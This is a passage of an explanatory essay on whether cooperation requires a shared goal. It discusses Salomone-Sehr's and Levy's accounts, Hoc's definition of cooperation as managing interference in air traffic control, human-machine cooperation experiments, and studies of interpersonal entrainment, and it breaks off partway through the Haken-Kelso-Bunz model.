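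Azealia doesn't try to outshine Bryn, and Bryn takes advantage of this. Azealia knows she is competitive and that if she forgets the arrangement, she will start competing and spoil the attack. So she makes it part of her intention that they will score through Bryn outshining her. Bryn intends the same thing, so they share an intention. But Salomone-Sehr says that under this description their activity isn't cooperative, because Bryn is exploiting Azealia's willingness to give way.

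This isn't very convincing by itself. Football teams often need one player to make a run so that another can score, and people would usually call the first player cooperative. A defender of Searle can also say that Azealia and Bryn share a simpler intention to score together, and that they cooperate under that description. Salomone-Sehr thinks this defence would make the dispute little more than terminological. He then changes the example so that Bryn has threatened Azealia before the match to make her accept the lesser part. In this version, he says, their scoring isn't cooperative under any description.

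Ludwig would presumably disagree, since he thinks people can cooperate under threat, though not voluntarily. But another of Salomone-Sehr's examples helps explain why someone might doubt that a shared intention is enough for cooperation. Managers may encourage employees to care about the firm's profits even when the extra effort doesn't benefit the employees, or harms them. The managers are then using a shared intention to exploit the employees. If sharing an intention were enough for cooperation, employees would be cooperating with their managers whenever the managers succeeded in changing what they want.

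### Two conditions and four test cases

Salomone-Sehr draws his two conditions for cooperation from these cases. The coordination condition requires people's activities to interlock in the service of a common purpose. The agency condition requires that nobody undermines or tries to undermine another's agency in carrying out the activity.

Activities interlock when they depend on one another in a relevant way. A shared intention can make activities interlock, but so can roles, commands and requests. If a supervisor gives instructions for a single project and the workers follow them, their activities interlock to serve that project. In an old-fashioned factory, the director may be the only person who has the project in mind.

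People who meet the coordination condition may not know that they are coordinating. Salomone-Sehr borrows a case from Ludwig in which operators at separate sites follow a procedure for launching nuclear missiles after an attack has cut off communication. The launch requires all of them, and each has reason to doubt that the others are alive, so none can tell whether a launch is taking place. If they have all survived, their activities are coordinated anyway.

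The agency condition excludes coercion, which bypasses a person's agency, and exploitation, which hijacks it. Salomone-Sehr connects this condition with the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between treating someone as an informant and treating them as a mere source of information. An informant is a fellow subject with a common purpose, while a mere source is an object from which to extract true beliefs.

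So Salomone-Sehr requires a common purpose for cooperation, but not a shared intention. The more easily activities acquire a common purpose, the less demanding this requirement is, and four of his cases help to test how easily they do.

The strangers on the beach are the easiest case because their activities don't interlock. The boxers in a clinch, who according to Salomone-Sehr have no common purpose, are harder. If they are fighting in a promoter's event, on the promoter's terms, their fighting serves a single project much as work on the assembly line does. He could reply that they cooperate in putting on a match but not in the clinch, which is sensible and close to what Ludwig says about chess. But this reply makes cooperation depend on how one describes an activity, and Salomone-Sehr dismissed a similar move as terminological when he imagined Searle's defenders making it.

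The commuters walking through a crowded underground station each adjust their speed and direction to the others. Salomone-Sehr considers it a strength of an account that it counts them as cooperating, though some readers may think this makes the account too weak. The commuters are doing something together, he says, because they are avoiding collisions and so sharing a crowded space, and station staff might thank them for their cooperation. The thanks are poor evidence, because a police officer may also thank people for their cooperation when they had no choice, and the agency condition implies that people in that position aren't cooperating.

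It is also unclear where the commuters' common purpose comes from. Each wants to reach a platform or an exit without bumping into anyone, so their goals match. If matching goals and mutual adjustment are enough for a common purpose, Salomone-Sehr's account is very close to the coordination view. If a common purpose needs something more, such as a transport authority's plan for the station, people who walk in exactly the same way along an unsupervised pavement aren't cooperating. The 2022 article doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't fully explain how activities come to interlock without shared intentions.

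In the last case, contestants in a singing competition have to sing duets, and the judges mark each singer individually on her ability to sing in unison. The singers are rivals, so they have no wish to help each other and arguably no reason to. Salomone-Sehr thinks they still cooperate, provided that neither undermines the other's agency, and concludes that cooperation doesn't require a willingness to help. This seems right, because a singer can't stay in unison without following her partner's pitch and timing.

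In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Salomone-Sehr distinguished between weaker and stronger forms of cooperativeness. A minimally cooperative partner who has committed to doing her part won't abandon the plan or hijack it. A strongly cooperative partner also treats other people's agency as something she can engage with, not just predict and work around. The rival singers could be minimally cooperative without being strongly cooperative.

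### Exploitation and the everyday notion

Olle Blomberg and Erik Malmqvist replied in *Ethics* two years later with *Cooperative activity, shared intention, and exploitation* (2024). They argue that Salomone-Sehr has captured a different notion of cooperation from the "sociopsychological" one that theories of shared agency have focused on. If they are right, the factory workers may cooperate in his sense without being a counterexample to Searle's or Bratman's claims.

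Salomone-Sehr says he is after the informal, everyday notion of cooperation, which he thinks is also the one the philosopher Paul Grice used to explain how listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is cooperative. But he also claims to have overturned an orthodoxy, which requires that he and his opponents be discussing the same thing. He has some grounds for saying that he and Ludwig are, because Ludwig's claim covers social cooperation among agents who act intentionally, and the factory workers are such agents. His examples prove much less against a philosopher who only wants to explain the close-knit activity of two people painting a house.

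Blomberg and Malmqvist also object that the agency condition is too demanding, because it makes cooperation incompatible with exploitation. In earlier work, Malmqvist and a co-author pointed out that exploitation isn't always like slavery, since it can occur even when everyone has consented to a transaction that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. They give the example of a woman who emigrates to escape poverty and has few options for work when she arrives.

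Suppose a cook takes an underpaid job in a restaurant kitchen. She and the owner cook side by side through a busy evening, passing each other pans and covering for each other's mistakes. On Salomone-Sehr's account, they aren't cooperating if the owner is exploiting her in the course of the work. But it is hard to believe that they aren't cooperating when they cook, even if the terms of her employment are unfair.

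Salomone-Sehr had already accepted this sort of consequence in 2022, when he granted that exploited workers may be better off than the unemployed but still denied that exploitative firms are cooperative. He could soften the consequence by distinguishing between groups. The agency condition applies to a collection of agents, so the kitchen staff may cooperate among themselves even if the larger group that includes the owner doesn't. However, this distinction doesn't soften the consequence for the cook and the owner.

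The case for excluding exploitation is weaker than the case for excluding coercion. A prisoner forced by soldiers to build a bridge has no real choice about taking part. But the cook chose her job, though from a poor set of options, and may use a good deal of skill and judgement in it. It would be simpler to say that she cooperates on unfair terms. Salomone-Sehr could make that change and keep his argument against shared intentions, since nobody exploits the workers in his factory example.

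### Acting together under a plan

*How to be minimalist about shared agency* (Salomone-Sehr, 2023) tries to explain what makes an activity shared when the participants have no shared intention. The paper is about acting together in general, whether cooperatively or not. Its account is meant to cover people who take part automatically, such as passengers getting off a packed subway train, and people who take part reluctantly or without knowing it.

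A woman who does most of the housework may be taking part in a plan, possibly one she didn't make, in which her husband has a career and she takes care of the practical work behind his success. Salomone-Sehr wants a notion of shared agency that lets a critic describe the couple this way. On his earlier account of cooperation, the couple's activity may fail the agency condition, but they could still be acting together.

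He sets three requirements for such a notion:

- It mustn't include people who merely cause something between them. Heavy coffee drinkers may together strain the water supply where coffee grows, but each of them is only drinking coffee.
- It must identify a common practical orientation, meaning some shared specification of how everyone's activities should go.
- People must follow this orientation non-coincidentally, which excludes strangers who happen to clean the same beach on the same day.

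Shared intentions meet all three requirements, but Salomone-Sehr argues that people can also act together without one, adapting an argument from the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro. A narcissistic dancer in a ballet company wishes she didn't have to share the audience's attention. If the other dancers failed to turn up, she wouldn't ring to find out why, and she would gladly perform alone. But if they do turn up, and each dances the part the choreographer assigned, they perform together even if the others are as narcissistic as she is.

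The company as a whole needn't have the intention either, because an authoritarian choreographer may have decided everything. This is a better answer to Searle's ballet example than observing that dancers have a choreographer, because the narcissistic dancers intend to follow only their own parts of the choreography.

Other philosophers have kept the shared intention but tried to make it less demanding. Salomone-Sehr cites Cédric Paternotte's 2014 article "Minimal Cooperation" as an attempt to reconcile shared intentions with activities that have many participants. Salomone-Sehr's reply to such attempts is that even a minimal shared intention requires either that people's intentions overlap or that the group has an intention of its own, and the narcissistic dancers meet neither condition. Someone in Paternotte's position could answer, as Ludwig might, that each dancer at least intends to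 play a part in a performance. A dancer who knows she is in a ballet will usually intend that much, so the example needs dancers who are unusually indifferent to the ballet as a whole.

In Salomone-Sehr's positive account, a plan does the work that others assign to a shared intention. A plan here is a description of how something with connected parts should operate, so a watch has a plan just as a production process does. People act together if and only if:

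1. their activities conform to a plan, and
2. that plan helps to explain why their activities jointly conform to it.

The second clause excludes coincidences. Suppose you and I have never communicated, and each of us randomly forms the intention that we both jump at the same moment in accordance with a shared plan. Salomone-Sehr argues that if we then do so, Ludwig's account counts us as jumping together intentionally, although nothing has coordinated us. Ludwig made a similar complaint about Searle, using the example of the three inmates who blow up a bridge. On the plan account, we act together only if the plan explains why we jump at the same moment.

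He describes two mechanisms, other than shared intentions, that can give a plan this role. A central planner can decide on the plan and assign its parts to different people, as the choreographer does. Or something like Darwinian selection can favour some patterns of activity over others, with no planner. For example, suppose that passengers once tried various ways of boarding trains, and the habit of letting others off first spread because it saved everyone time. That success would help explain why passengers follow the pattern now.

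In the notes to a lecture on *Salomone-Sehr's Minimalist Account of Joint Action*, Butterfill calls this account perhaps the best available attempt to explain joint action without shared intentions, but he raises two difficulties. One concerns two conditions that Salomone-Sehr adds to exclude cases in which a plan leads to the right behaviour by the wrong route. The plan's content must include the plan's own role in bringing about people's conformity to it, and the plan must play that role in the way it stipulates. A choreographer's plan can meet these conditions, but a pattern that has arisen by selection describes how people have behaved, and it is hard to see how its content could include its own effect on how they will behave.

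In most of Salomone-Sehr's examples, somebody intends the whole activity. The director intends the production, the choreographer intends the ballet and Dominique intends the lesson. These examples show that not every participant needs such an intention. To show that people can act together when nobody intends what they do together, either the appeal to selection must succeed or he must explain the commuters without relying on a planner.

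Butterfill also raises a counterexample. A company adopts a "Culture Fit Initiative", a written plan to ensure that new employees integrate smoothly. A screener in the personnel department uses software that scores applicants on factors such as their education, previous employers and listed hobbies. The hiring manager then interviews the high scorers, using a form that gives heavy weight to the same factors. Both would get worse performance reviews if they departed from the procedure. Neither intends to discriminate by race or gender, but together they produce a uniform workforce. Butterfill contrasts them with a surgical team performing a heart operation. He says that both groups meet the conditions of the plan account, but only the surgical team has the common practical orientation that Salomone-Sehr requires.

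This objection seems weaker than the one about selection. Salomone-Sehr explains a common practical orientation as a shared specification of how people's activities should go, and the written procedure provides one. He could say that the screener and the manager select for culture fit together. It wouldn't follow that they discriminate together, if discrimination is a side effect and not part of the plan. He also wants his notion to reveal arrangements that people carry out without realising it, so he might be glad to include the hiring case.

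### Collective goals and degrees of cooperation

Butterfill defines a collective goal as an outcome that the coordination of people's actions normally makes more likely. A collective goal requires neither a shared intention nor a plan. The commuters' adjustments to one another normally make it more likely that everyone gets through the station without a collision, so that outcome is a collective goal whether or not there is a plan for the station.

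However, the boxers may also have a collective goal in this sense. When two boxers hold each other in a clinch, they are normally less likely to land clean punches. So the absence of clean punches may count as a collective goal of their actions, at least if their mutual adjustment is the relevant type of coordination. Butterfill can accept this, because he says that a collective goal by itself implies nothing about cooperation. But if Salomone-Sehr's account required a collective goal instead of a common purpose, it would no longer exclude the boxers.

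A more radical proposal drops collective goals as well. The philosopher Yair Levy makes it in *Joint Action Without Joint Intention (or Goal)*, a talk listed for 1 July in the programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's annual conference (ESPP, 2026). Levy agrees with critics who find Bratman's account too complex for small children and animals, and adds that it wrongly gives priority to stable, planned cooperation over spontaneous, short-lived cooperation. He thinks attempts to repair the account by appealing to joint goals, including Butterfill's, share its deeper fault, because people can act together without joint goals or joint intentions.

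Levy's alternative, the dynamic account, explains acting together by what each person does, what each is disposed to do and their surroundings. Two people painting a house together divide up the work, keep out of each other's way and comment on how it is going. Either would also give the other paint if the other ran out, even if this never happens. Surroundings can help too, as when a picnic basket with two handles prompts two people to lift it together. The rules of a game can similarly lead players who arrive in an aggressive mood to do something friendly and cooperative.

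His formula uses the letter V for any activity. When two people V together, each of them

1. plays a part in their V-ing, and
2. acts, or is disposed to act, in enough of the ways that facilitate the other's V-ing, where this isn't meant only to facilitate her own.

Cooperation then comes in degrees, as it does for Butterfill, but Levy measures it differently. People are more cooperative the more types of cooperative action or disposition they show, and the more thorough these are. A painter who only keeps out of her partner's way is less cooperative than one who also passes the brushes and holds the ladder. An activity counts as cooperative without qualification if it reaches a threshold on at least one of these scales, though there needn't be a sharp point at which cooperation begins.

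Levy's last clause excludes someone who treats a partner merely as a means, so it correctly excludes Ludwig's two cooks, who treat each other like machines. It also seems to exclude the rival duet singers if each follows the other's timing only to improve her own marks, though Salomone-Sehr counts them as cooperating. The clause is also hard to reconcile with what Levy says about games. An aggressive chess player may keep to the rules only because she wants to win, and then whatever she does to make her opponent's game possible is meant only to help her win. Levy could relax the clause for games, but then there would be good reason to relax it for the singers too.

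It is also unclear whether the formula works without any sort of shared goal, since it applies only when both people are doing the same thing, V. Suppose two flatmates are each cooking their own dinner in a small kitchen. Out of consideration, each steps aside when the other needs the sink, and moves a pan to free a ring on the stove. If V is "making dinner for the two of us", neither is playing a part in it and they aren't doing it together. If V is "using the kitchen", both are doing it and each is making it easier for the other, so by Levy's account they may well be cooperating, although neither cares what the other eats.

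## Cooperation as the management of interference between activities

In 1996 Jean-Michel Hoc published a definition of cooperation that would cover the two flatmates who cook separate dinners in one small kitchen. As Guiost, Debernard and colleagues quote it in *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported by a Meta-Common Workspace*, the definition sets two minimal conditions for two agents to be in a cooperative situation:

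1. Each strives towards goals and can interfere with the other over goals, resources, procedures and so on.
2. Each tries to manage the interference so as to facilitate the individual activities, the common task when there is one, or both.

The flatmates can interfere with each other in all three ways. They compete for a resource because both need the sink. Their goals clash if one wants the window open to let out the steam and the other wants it shut so that her dough will rise. Their procedures clash if one washes up as he goes and the other leaves everything until the end. On Hoc's definition, they cooperate if each tries to deal with these clashes in a way that makes the cooking easier, but not if each keeps the sink for as long as possible.

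Guiost and colleagues explain that the goals in the first condition are those of a particular task, such as keeping two aircraft apart, and not those of the whole process that the agents supervise. Hoc also allows that agents may only partly achieve the symmetry in the definition. This matters for machines because a person may do a lot to accommodate a computer that does little in return.

The definition doesn't presuppose a common task, and the situations Hoc studied help explain why. Early research on people and computers mostly concerned static work such as typing or programming, in which the user fully controls the computer. Hoc studied aircraft, factories and air traffic, where people and machines both act on a situation that keeps changing whatever they do. Agents in such situations take up and drop goals, so it is hard to specify in advance one task that covers everything they do.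 Hoc's definition instead picks out the extra work an agent has to do whenever another agent's activity can affect its own. A pilot may want a shorter route while a controller wants more distance between aircraft, but they still have to deal with each other.

In *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, Millot and Lemoine (1998) give a stricter version of the second condition, in which each agent tries to detect and process interference to make the *other's* activities easier. An agent could perhaps meet the condition quoted by Guiost and colleagues by looking for whatever eases both activities, including its own, but Millot and Lemoine's version requires it to act for its partner's benefit.

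### Kinds of interference

Hoc distinguishes four kinds of interference, which are easiest to see in air traffic control. Each sector of airspace has a planning controller, who coordinates with neighbouring sectors and looks for problems early, and an executive or radar controller, who gives instructions to the aircraft. Controllers call it a conflict when aircraft are on course to come too close to each other.

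| Kind of interference | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | One agent's activity depends on another's | The radar controller can't send an aircraft into the next sector at a new height until the planning controller has arranged it |
| Interaction | Each agent's activity constrains the other's | One controller wants an aircraft to climb through a height at which another controller wants to keep a second aircraft |
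| Mutual control | One agent checks what another does and may object | A controller notices that a colleague has sent an aircraft to a height already in use |
| Redundancy | Either agent could do the same thing, so they have to settle who does it | Two controllers see the same conflict, and either could call the pilot |

The same kind of interference can be good or bad. Redundancy wastes effort if both controllers call the pilot, but it prevents an accident if one of them has missed the conflict.

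Millot and Vanderhaegen, in *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems*, list a common goal as an example of positive interference. They therefore treat it as something cooperating agents may discover and use among the relations between their activities, whereas under the goal requirement it is a condition that agents must meet before they can cooperate.

### Three levels of cooperative activity

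Hoc also sorts cooperative activities by how far ahead the agents look. At the lowest level, cooperation in action, agents create, detect, anticipate and resolve interference as they work. For example, a controller who hears her colleague turn an aircraft to the left may delay her own instruction to another aircraft. She may need to work out what he is trying to do, but she doesn't have to adopt his goal.

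At the next level, cooperation in planning, agents build and maintain a common frame of reference, which includes their common goals, their plans, who is doing what, and how they see the situation. At the highest level, which Hoc calls meta-cooperation, they draw on experience of working together to develop a code for communicating and models of themselves and each other. A controller may know that her partner prefers turning aircraft to changing their altitude, and that she herself tends to act late.

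A common goal therefore enters only at the second level, as one part of the common frame of reference. Agents who only adjust to each other from moment to moment already count as cooperating. The coordination view depends on this point, but the point follows from how Hoc arranged his categories and doesn't show that people or machines often cooperate at the first level alone.

The term "common frame of reference" comes from the psychologist Jacques Leplat. Guiost and colleagues describe how operators build one by telling each other how they see the situation. To save time, each also guesses at the other's view, and sometimes gets it partly wrong. Lemoine Pacaux (1998), in *Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes*, calls such a guess an "alter" representation, borrowing the term from earlier research, and says it can be about a machine as well as a person. The two don't have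 to want the same thing to do any of this. If you want to finish early and I want to save fuel, a frame that records both goals correctly may be more useful to us than one that records a vague shared goal.

### Two controllers in one sector

Hoc and Carlier (2002), in *Role of a Common Frame of Reference in Cognitive Cooperation*, wanted to know what a computer would have to be able to do to share the work of detecting and resolving conflicts with a person. They set up an artificial arrangement in which two radar controllers managed the same simulated sector in heavy traffic, then recorded and analysed what the controllers said to each other.

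They concluded that building and updating a common frame of reference was a crucial part of the controllers' cooperation. It also helped them detect and resolve interference implicitly. If both controllers know that one is dealing with two northbound aircraft, the other can leave those aircraft alone without either mentioning it.

Lemoine Pacaux used a similar method in related experiments. She coded what controllers said according to whether they were gathering information, diagnosing a problem, making a decision or cooperating, and compared these codes with what they did and what was happening in the traffic. She coded cooperation between people separately from cooperation with the machine.

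Other research on rapid work, including that of two-seat fighter crews, shows in more detail what partners discuss when time is limited. They first recall and confirm the plan, who does what, and the decisions at key points. This reduces the risk that one partner's action will fatally disrupt the other's, or that neither will take an action because each has left it to the other.

These studies provide good evidence that a common frame of reference is useful, but weaker evidence about which level of cooperation matters most. People discuss plans, but someone who waits half a second for a colleague to finish usually doesn't announce it, so an analysis of speech may miss much of the cooperation in action. In field studies, Rognin and Blanquart (*Human communication, mutual awareness and system dependability*) found that controllers spontaneously rely on the redundancy and variety of human communication,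 including its several channels. A transcript may capture only some of that communication.

The simulations also do not test whether cooperation needs a shared goal. Both of Hoc and Carlier's controllers were trying to keep aircraft apart in the same sector, so their goals matched from the start. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary the goals and see whether the controllers still tried to ease each other's work.

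### Machines that know how to cooperate

Millot and Lemoine used Hoc's definition to specify what a cooperative machine must be able to do. An agent needs know-how, which is the ability to do the task by itself. It also needs know-how-to-cooperate, which is the ability to manage interference between goals and to facilitate the goals of other agents. Millot and Vanderhaegen associate the first of these with coordination and the second with "generous" behaviour. They add a need to cooperate, which depends on things like the agent's workload, competence and trust in the other.

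The reported experiments used SPECTRA, a simulator on which an air traffic controller and a computer shared the work. Fifteen controllers, nine of them experts, dealt with traffic containing 54 conflicts, first without the computer's help and then with it in two modes. In the explicit mode, the controller decided which conflicts to give the computer and could take them back. In the implicit mode, the computer decided, using an estimate of how demanding the work was, and its decision was final. The computer could detect every conflict but could solve only those between two aircraft.

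| | No help | Explicit mode | Implicit mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the controllers' own conflicts that they detected | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Share of those detected that they handled correctly | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Both steps together | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The aircraft also used less fuel when the controllers had help. But the controllers then had fewer conflicts to deal with, so they may have done better simply because they were less busy. The better results in the implicit mode are a problem for the view that more cooperation produces better work, since the person had no part in deciding who did what. Lemoine Pacaux, describing earlier air traffic experiments of this type, says that controllers came to trust the computer when they allocated the work themselves, but performance suffered somewhat. When the computer allocated the work, performance improved but trust became a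 problem.

A later version of SPECTRA showed that an agreed overall goal doesn't prevent trouble over procedures. The computer and the controllers were both supposed to keep the same aircraft apart, but Guiost and colleagues report that the computer sometimes proposed strategies at odds with the controllers' own, which made it harder for the controllers to solve conflicts between aircraft.

The engineers responded with a system called AMANDA, which gives the controllers and a computer assistant a common workspace on a screen. It displays each conflict as a cluster of aircraft, along with the strategy for solving it and the instructions to be sent. To avoid clashes, the designers left it to the controllers to define the problem and choose the strategy. The assistant can add aircraft to the problem, and it works out a detailed solution that follows the controllers' strategy. The controllers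 then either send the instructions themselves or delegate this to the assistant.

In trials with twice the normal traffic, the alarm for imminent conflicts never went off, and the controllers were better able to anticipate conflicts. The absence of alarms doesn't show how much the workspace helped, and the system also changed how the two human controllers divided their work. But *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems* also reports that assistance based on the common frame of reference made controllers more effective and more aware of the situation. The goal of keeping aircraft apart already existed, and AMANDA added information about what each party was doing and how.

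### Common goals in the study of work

Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon, two early theorists of computer-supported cooperative work (people using computers to work with one another), questioned whether the phrase "common goal" describes what happens in working groups. People in a group have many goals of different scope, along with different motives and ways of thinking, and the group's decisions come out of the interaction between them. When a hospital sends a patient home, for example, the doctor may want her to recover, the ward manager may want the bed, and the pharmacist may just want the prescription to be right.

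That is a good reason to doubt that people at work generally have matching goals, but not to drop every version of the goal requirement. Schmidt describes cooperative work as arising when people engaged in a common task depend on one another and have to coordinate. The hospital staff have the common task of discharging the patient, whatever each of them wants from it. Schmidt's common task looks much like what Salomone-Sehr calls a common purpose. Hoc goes further than Schmidt, because his definition applies even without a common task.

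Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston changed their definition of coordination in a way that brings it closer to Hoc's. Their 1990 version, which Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) quote in *Teaming Up with AI*, said that the activities were performed "to achieve a goal". By 1994, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, they had shortened the definition to managing dependencies between activities.

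Some of their dependencies resemble Hoc's kinds of interference. One activity may be a prerequisite for another, which people can handle by notifying each other when they finish. Two activities may have to happen at the same time, which requires scheduling. Several activities may need the same limited resource. If three workers need one machine, they can use it in order of arrival, take fixed time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it.

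None of these methods requires the workers to want the same thing. Malone and Crowston explicitly include people with conflicting interests, and they treat both cooperation and competition as ways of managing dependencies. But they are defining coordination, and they remark in a footnote that cooperation usually implies shared goals, so it would be a mistake to cite them as saying that people can cooperate without a shared goal.

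Hoc's second condition distinguishes cooperation from coordination. The three workers may coordinate their use of the machine while each resents the time the others spend on it. To cooperate in Hoc's sense, they have to try to manage the clash themselves, in a way that makes the work easier. In Malone and Crowston's sense of coordination, a manager or a computer program can do the coordinating for them.

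Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give the example of AI agents that share a budget for a software project. One agent estimates how much the quality of each step would improve with more money, and an ordinary algorithm then divides the budget. In initial experiments, this preserved more of the project's quality than letting an AI agent divide the money directly, especially when money was short. The algorithm manages a dependency between the agents, but the agents doing the steps needn't try to help one another. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen reserve the word "cooperation" for cases where rational players have incentives to put a common goal ahead of their personal interests.

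### Whether the definition admits too much

Hoc's definition excludes the boxers in a clinch, because each manages the interference to frustrate the other. Road traffic is a harder case. Cohen and Levesque (1991) point out in *Teamwork* that we wouldn't call ordinary traffic teamwork, even though signs and rules coordinate the drivers. A group that decides to drive somewhere in convoy is different, because it seems to act more like a single agent with its own goals and intentions.

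Drivers who only obey the signs may not meet Hoc's second condition, since they needn't be trying to make anyone's journey easier. But drivers do meet it when they leave gaps where two lanes merge so that cars from each lane can take turns, and so do considerate commuters in a crowded station. If this behavior isn't enough to count as cooperation, Hoc's definition is too weak.

Hoc's best answer is that cooperation is broader than teamwork. It is natural to say that drivers cooperate when they let each other in, even if they will never meet again and are going to different places. Cohen and Levesque explain what a convoy has in addition, and Hoc can accept their explanation. A supporter of the goal requirement can restrict it to teamwork, but then it no longer applies to cooperation in general.

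Coercion is a harder case for Hoc's definition. Suppose a robber forces a bank clerk to carry the money to his car. The clerk tries to keep up and the robber holds the doors open, so each is trying to make the other's activity easier. Hoc's conditions don't mention threats, so the two seem to be cooperating. Ludwig could accept that result. Anyone who can't could add Salomone-Sehr's agency condition to Hoc's definition and still hold that cooperation doesn't require a common task.

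One-sided accommodation is also a problem, because of Hoc's remark about symmetry. Someone mowing the edges of a lawn may keep out of the way of a robot mower that takes no account of him. If the definition requires each agent to try to make the activities easier, the two aren't cooperating. If machines are exempt from that requirement, almost any device that people learn to work around counts as a cooperative partner. It seems better to keep the requirement for both sides and accept that some pairs meet it only to a degree.

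The definition may also exclude too much. After making their pact, Searle's business graduates may move to different cities and never affect one another's work. They aren't cooperating under Hoc's definition, because their activities don't interfere. That result is reasonable for explaining how agents work side by side, but it means Hoc's conditions can't replace every account of acting together.

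### Whether easing another's work means sharing a goal

A defender of the goal requirement can object that Hoc's second condition brings back the shared goal that he left out of the first. The pilot wants a shorter route, and the controller wants more distance between aircraft. If the controller tries to make the pilot's activity easier, she wants him to get a shorter route, at least where that is safe. If he tries to make hers easier, he wants the aircraft to stay well apart. Each then wants both things, so their goals match.

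Mutual control strengthens the objection. A controller who tells a colleague that his instruction is wrong makes his work harder, at least for the moment. She can still be said to facilitate something only if there is a standard by which the work goes better after the correction, and the obvious standard is the common task of keeping aircraft apart. Lemoine Pacaux, whose thesis Hoc co-supervised, gives Hoc's definition and then immediately says that the initial goal, to supervise and control the process, is common.

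One reply is that people can make an activity easier without sharing its goal. A proofreader can correct the spelling in an article even if she hopes nobody will believe its argument. She improves the article by its writer's standard, so even correcting someone doesn't require a common task. *L'action collective* similarly defines reciprocal cooperation as Pierre's acts helping Jean towards Jean's goal and Jean's acts helping Pierre towards Pierre's. This definition includes unintended help, whereas Hoc requires each agent to try to help.

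An objector will say that the proofreader and the author do share a goal, which is that the article contain no spelling mistakes. That seems right. When someone intentionally helps with an activity, there is usually some related result that both people want. The objection therefore largely succeeds as a claim about matching goals, at least when the agents know what they are helping each other to do.

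Two agents can each have a reason to ease the other's work without having a common payoff. Suppose each counts a minute saved by the other as worth a fifth of a minute saved by themselves. If *a* is the time the first agent saves and *b* the time the second saves, the first values an outcome at *a* + 0.2*b*, and the second values it at *b* + 0.2*a*. Each would give up one minute to save the other ten, since that is worth −1 + 2 = 1 to the one who gives it up. But if they must choose between a plan that saves the first agent ten minutes and one that saves the second agent ten minutes, the first values the plans at 10 and 2 and the second values them at 2 and 10, so they disagree about which to choose.

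The pilot and the controller needn't share an intention either. Each can make the other's work easier without intending that they do anything together, and certainly without the interlocking intentions that Bratman describes. And their goals match in this case because they are willing to help each other. The objector has shown that people who help each other come to want some of the same things as a result, but not that they need a common goal before they can start.

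Someone who accepts Hoc's definition can deny that cooperation requires a common task, a shared intention or a common payoff, but has little reason to deny that cooperating agents usually have a collective goal. When two agents manage interference to make both activities easier, in a way that normally works, they make it more likely that both activities will succeed. The success of both is then a collective goal in Butterfill's sense. Hoc's definition requires only that the agents try, however, so two very clumsy agents might cooperate without having a collective goal.

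## Coordination that arises from moving and perceiving together

Agents who cooperate in Hoc's sense try to make each other's work easier. But people also fall into step without trying to help each other. Psychologists call this entrainment, in which one rhythm comes to keep time with another that affects it. If entrainment is cooperation, it is about the simplest possible case of cooperation without a shared goal.

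### Rocking chairs

Early experiments had pairs of people swing pendulums by the wrist while watching each other. Critics doubted that this resembled ordinary life, so Goodman, Isenhower and colleagues tested pairs sitting side by side in rocking chairs (*Interpersonal phase entrainment rocking chair movements*).

*Autism and social disconnection in interpersonal rocking* (Marsh, Isenhower and colleagues, 2013) describes the method used with adults. The experimenters tell participants that they are studying the ergonomics of rocking chairs. They ask each person to attend to the other's chair and rock at her own pace, while sensors track both chairs for a minute or two. They measure relative phase, the difference between the two chairs' positions in their rocking cycles. At 0° (in-phase), both chairs are furthest forward at the same moment, and at 180° (anti-phase), one is furthest forward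 when the other is furthest back.

By chance, a pair would be roughly in phase about 11% of the time. Pairs with no other task have reached 45%, and pairs also doing a task such as memorising words have reached about 20%.

Marsh and colleagues then tried the method with children. A parent read a story aloud while rocking to a metronome in one ear, and nobody told the child to rock during the story. The typically developing children tended to rock in phase with the parent, but the autistic children didn't. The groups were small (fifteen and eight children), so the comparison is tentative. Because the metronome fixed the parent's pace, any synchrony came from the child alone, which means two people can keep time even when only one of them adjusts.

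People also entrain when they are trying to do something else. In *Modulation of individual auditory-motor coordination dynamics through interpersonal visual coupling* (2017), pairs were told to move to a beat, not to each other, but they moved more closely in phase when face to face. In *Likability's Effect on Interpersonal Motor Coordination* (2017), an experimenter's accomplice tapped one and a half times as fast as each participant. The more participants looked at the tapping, the more their own sped up, however likeable the accomplice was. *Bodily synchronization underlying joke telling* (2014) found that people telling each other jokes moved in time to some extent even when they faced away from each other.

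But entrainment is less reliable than these results suggest. In *Failure Of Spontaneous Phase Locking For Side-By-Side Walkers In Visual Contact* (2016), Elam, Norris and colleagues put pairs of strangers on neighbouring treadmills for five minutes. They set the speeds so that the two people's step rates would be either similar or 12% apart, and told half the pairs to try to synchronise. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in step, scaled so that 0% is the level expected by chance.

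| | Similar stepping rates | Rates 12% apart |
|---|---|---|
| Told to synchronise | 94% | 28% |
| Not told to | 17% | 0% |

Elam and colleagues were surprised because unpublished recordings of people walking together in public suggested that they fall into step about 60% of the time when their rates are similar. They suspect that it matters whether the walkers know each other. The instructions may matter too, since the adults in the rocking-chair experiments had been asked to attend to each other's chairs.

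### Why two rhythms lock together

The standard mathematical model of entrainment began with a finger exercise. If you wag your index fingers in anti-phase, so that one bends while the other straightens, and then speed up, at some point they will switch to bending together. They won't switch back if you slow down.

Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements*, developed a model that reproduces this switch. In its simplest form, it is one equation for the relative phase φ:

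dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here *a* and *b* are positive numbers that give the strength of the two terms. The right-hand side is zero at φ = 0 (in-phase) and at φ = π (anti-phase, or 180°), so fingers that are exactly in either pattern will stay in it. A pattern is stable if the fingers also return to it after a small disturbance.

Near φ = 0, sin φ is approximately φ and sin 2φ is approximately 2φ. The equation becomes dφ/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)φ, so a small disturbance shrinks and in-phase movement is always stable.

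For anti-phase movement, write φ = π + ε, where ε is a small disturbance. Then sin φ ≈ −ε and sin 2φ ≈ 2ε, which gives

dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b)ε

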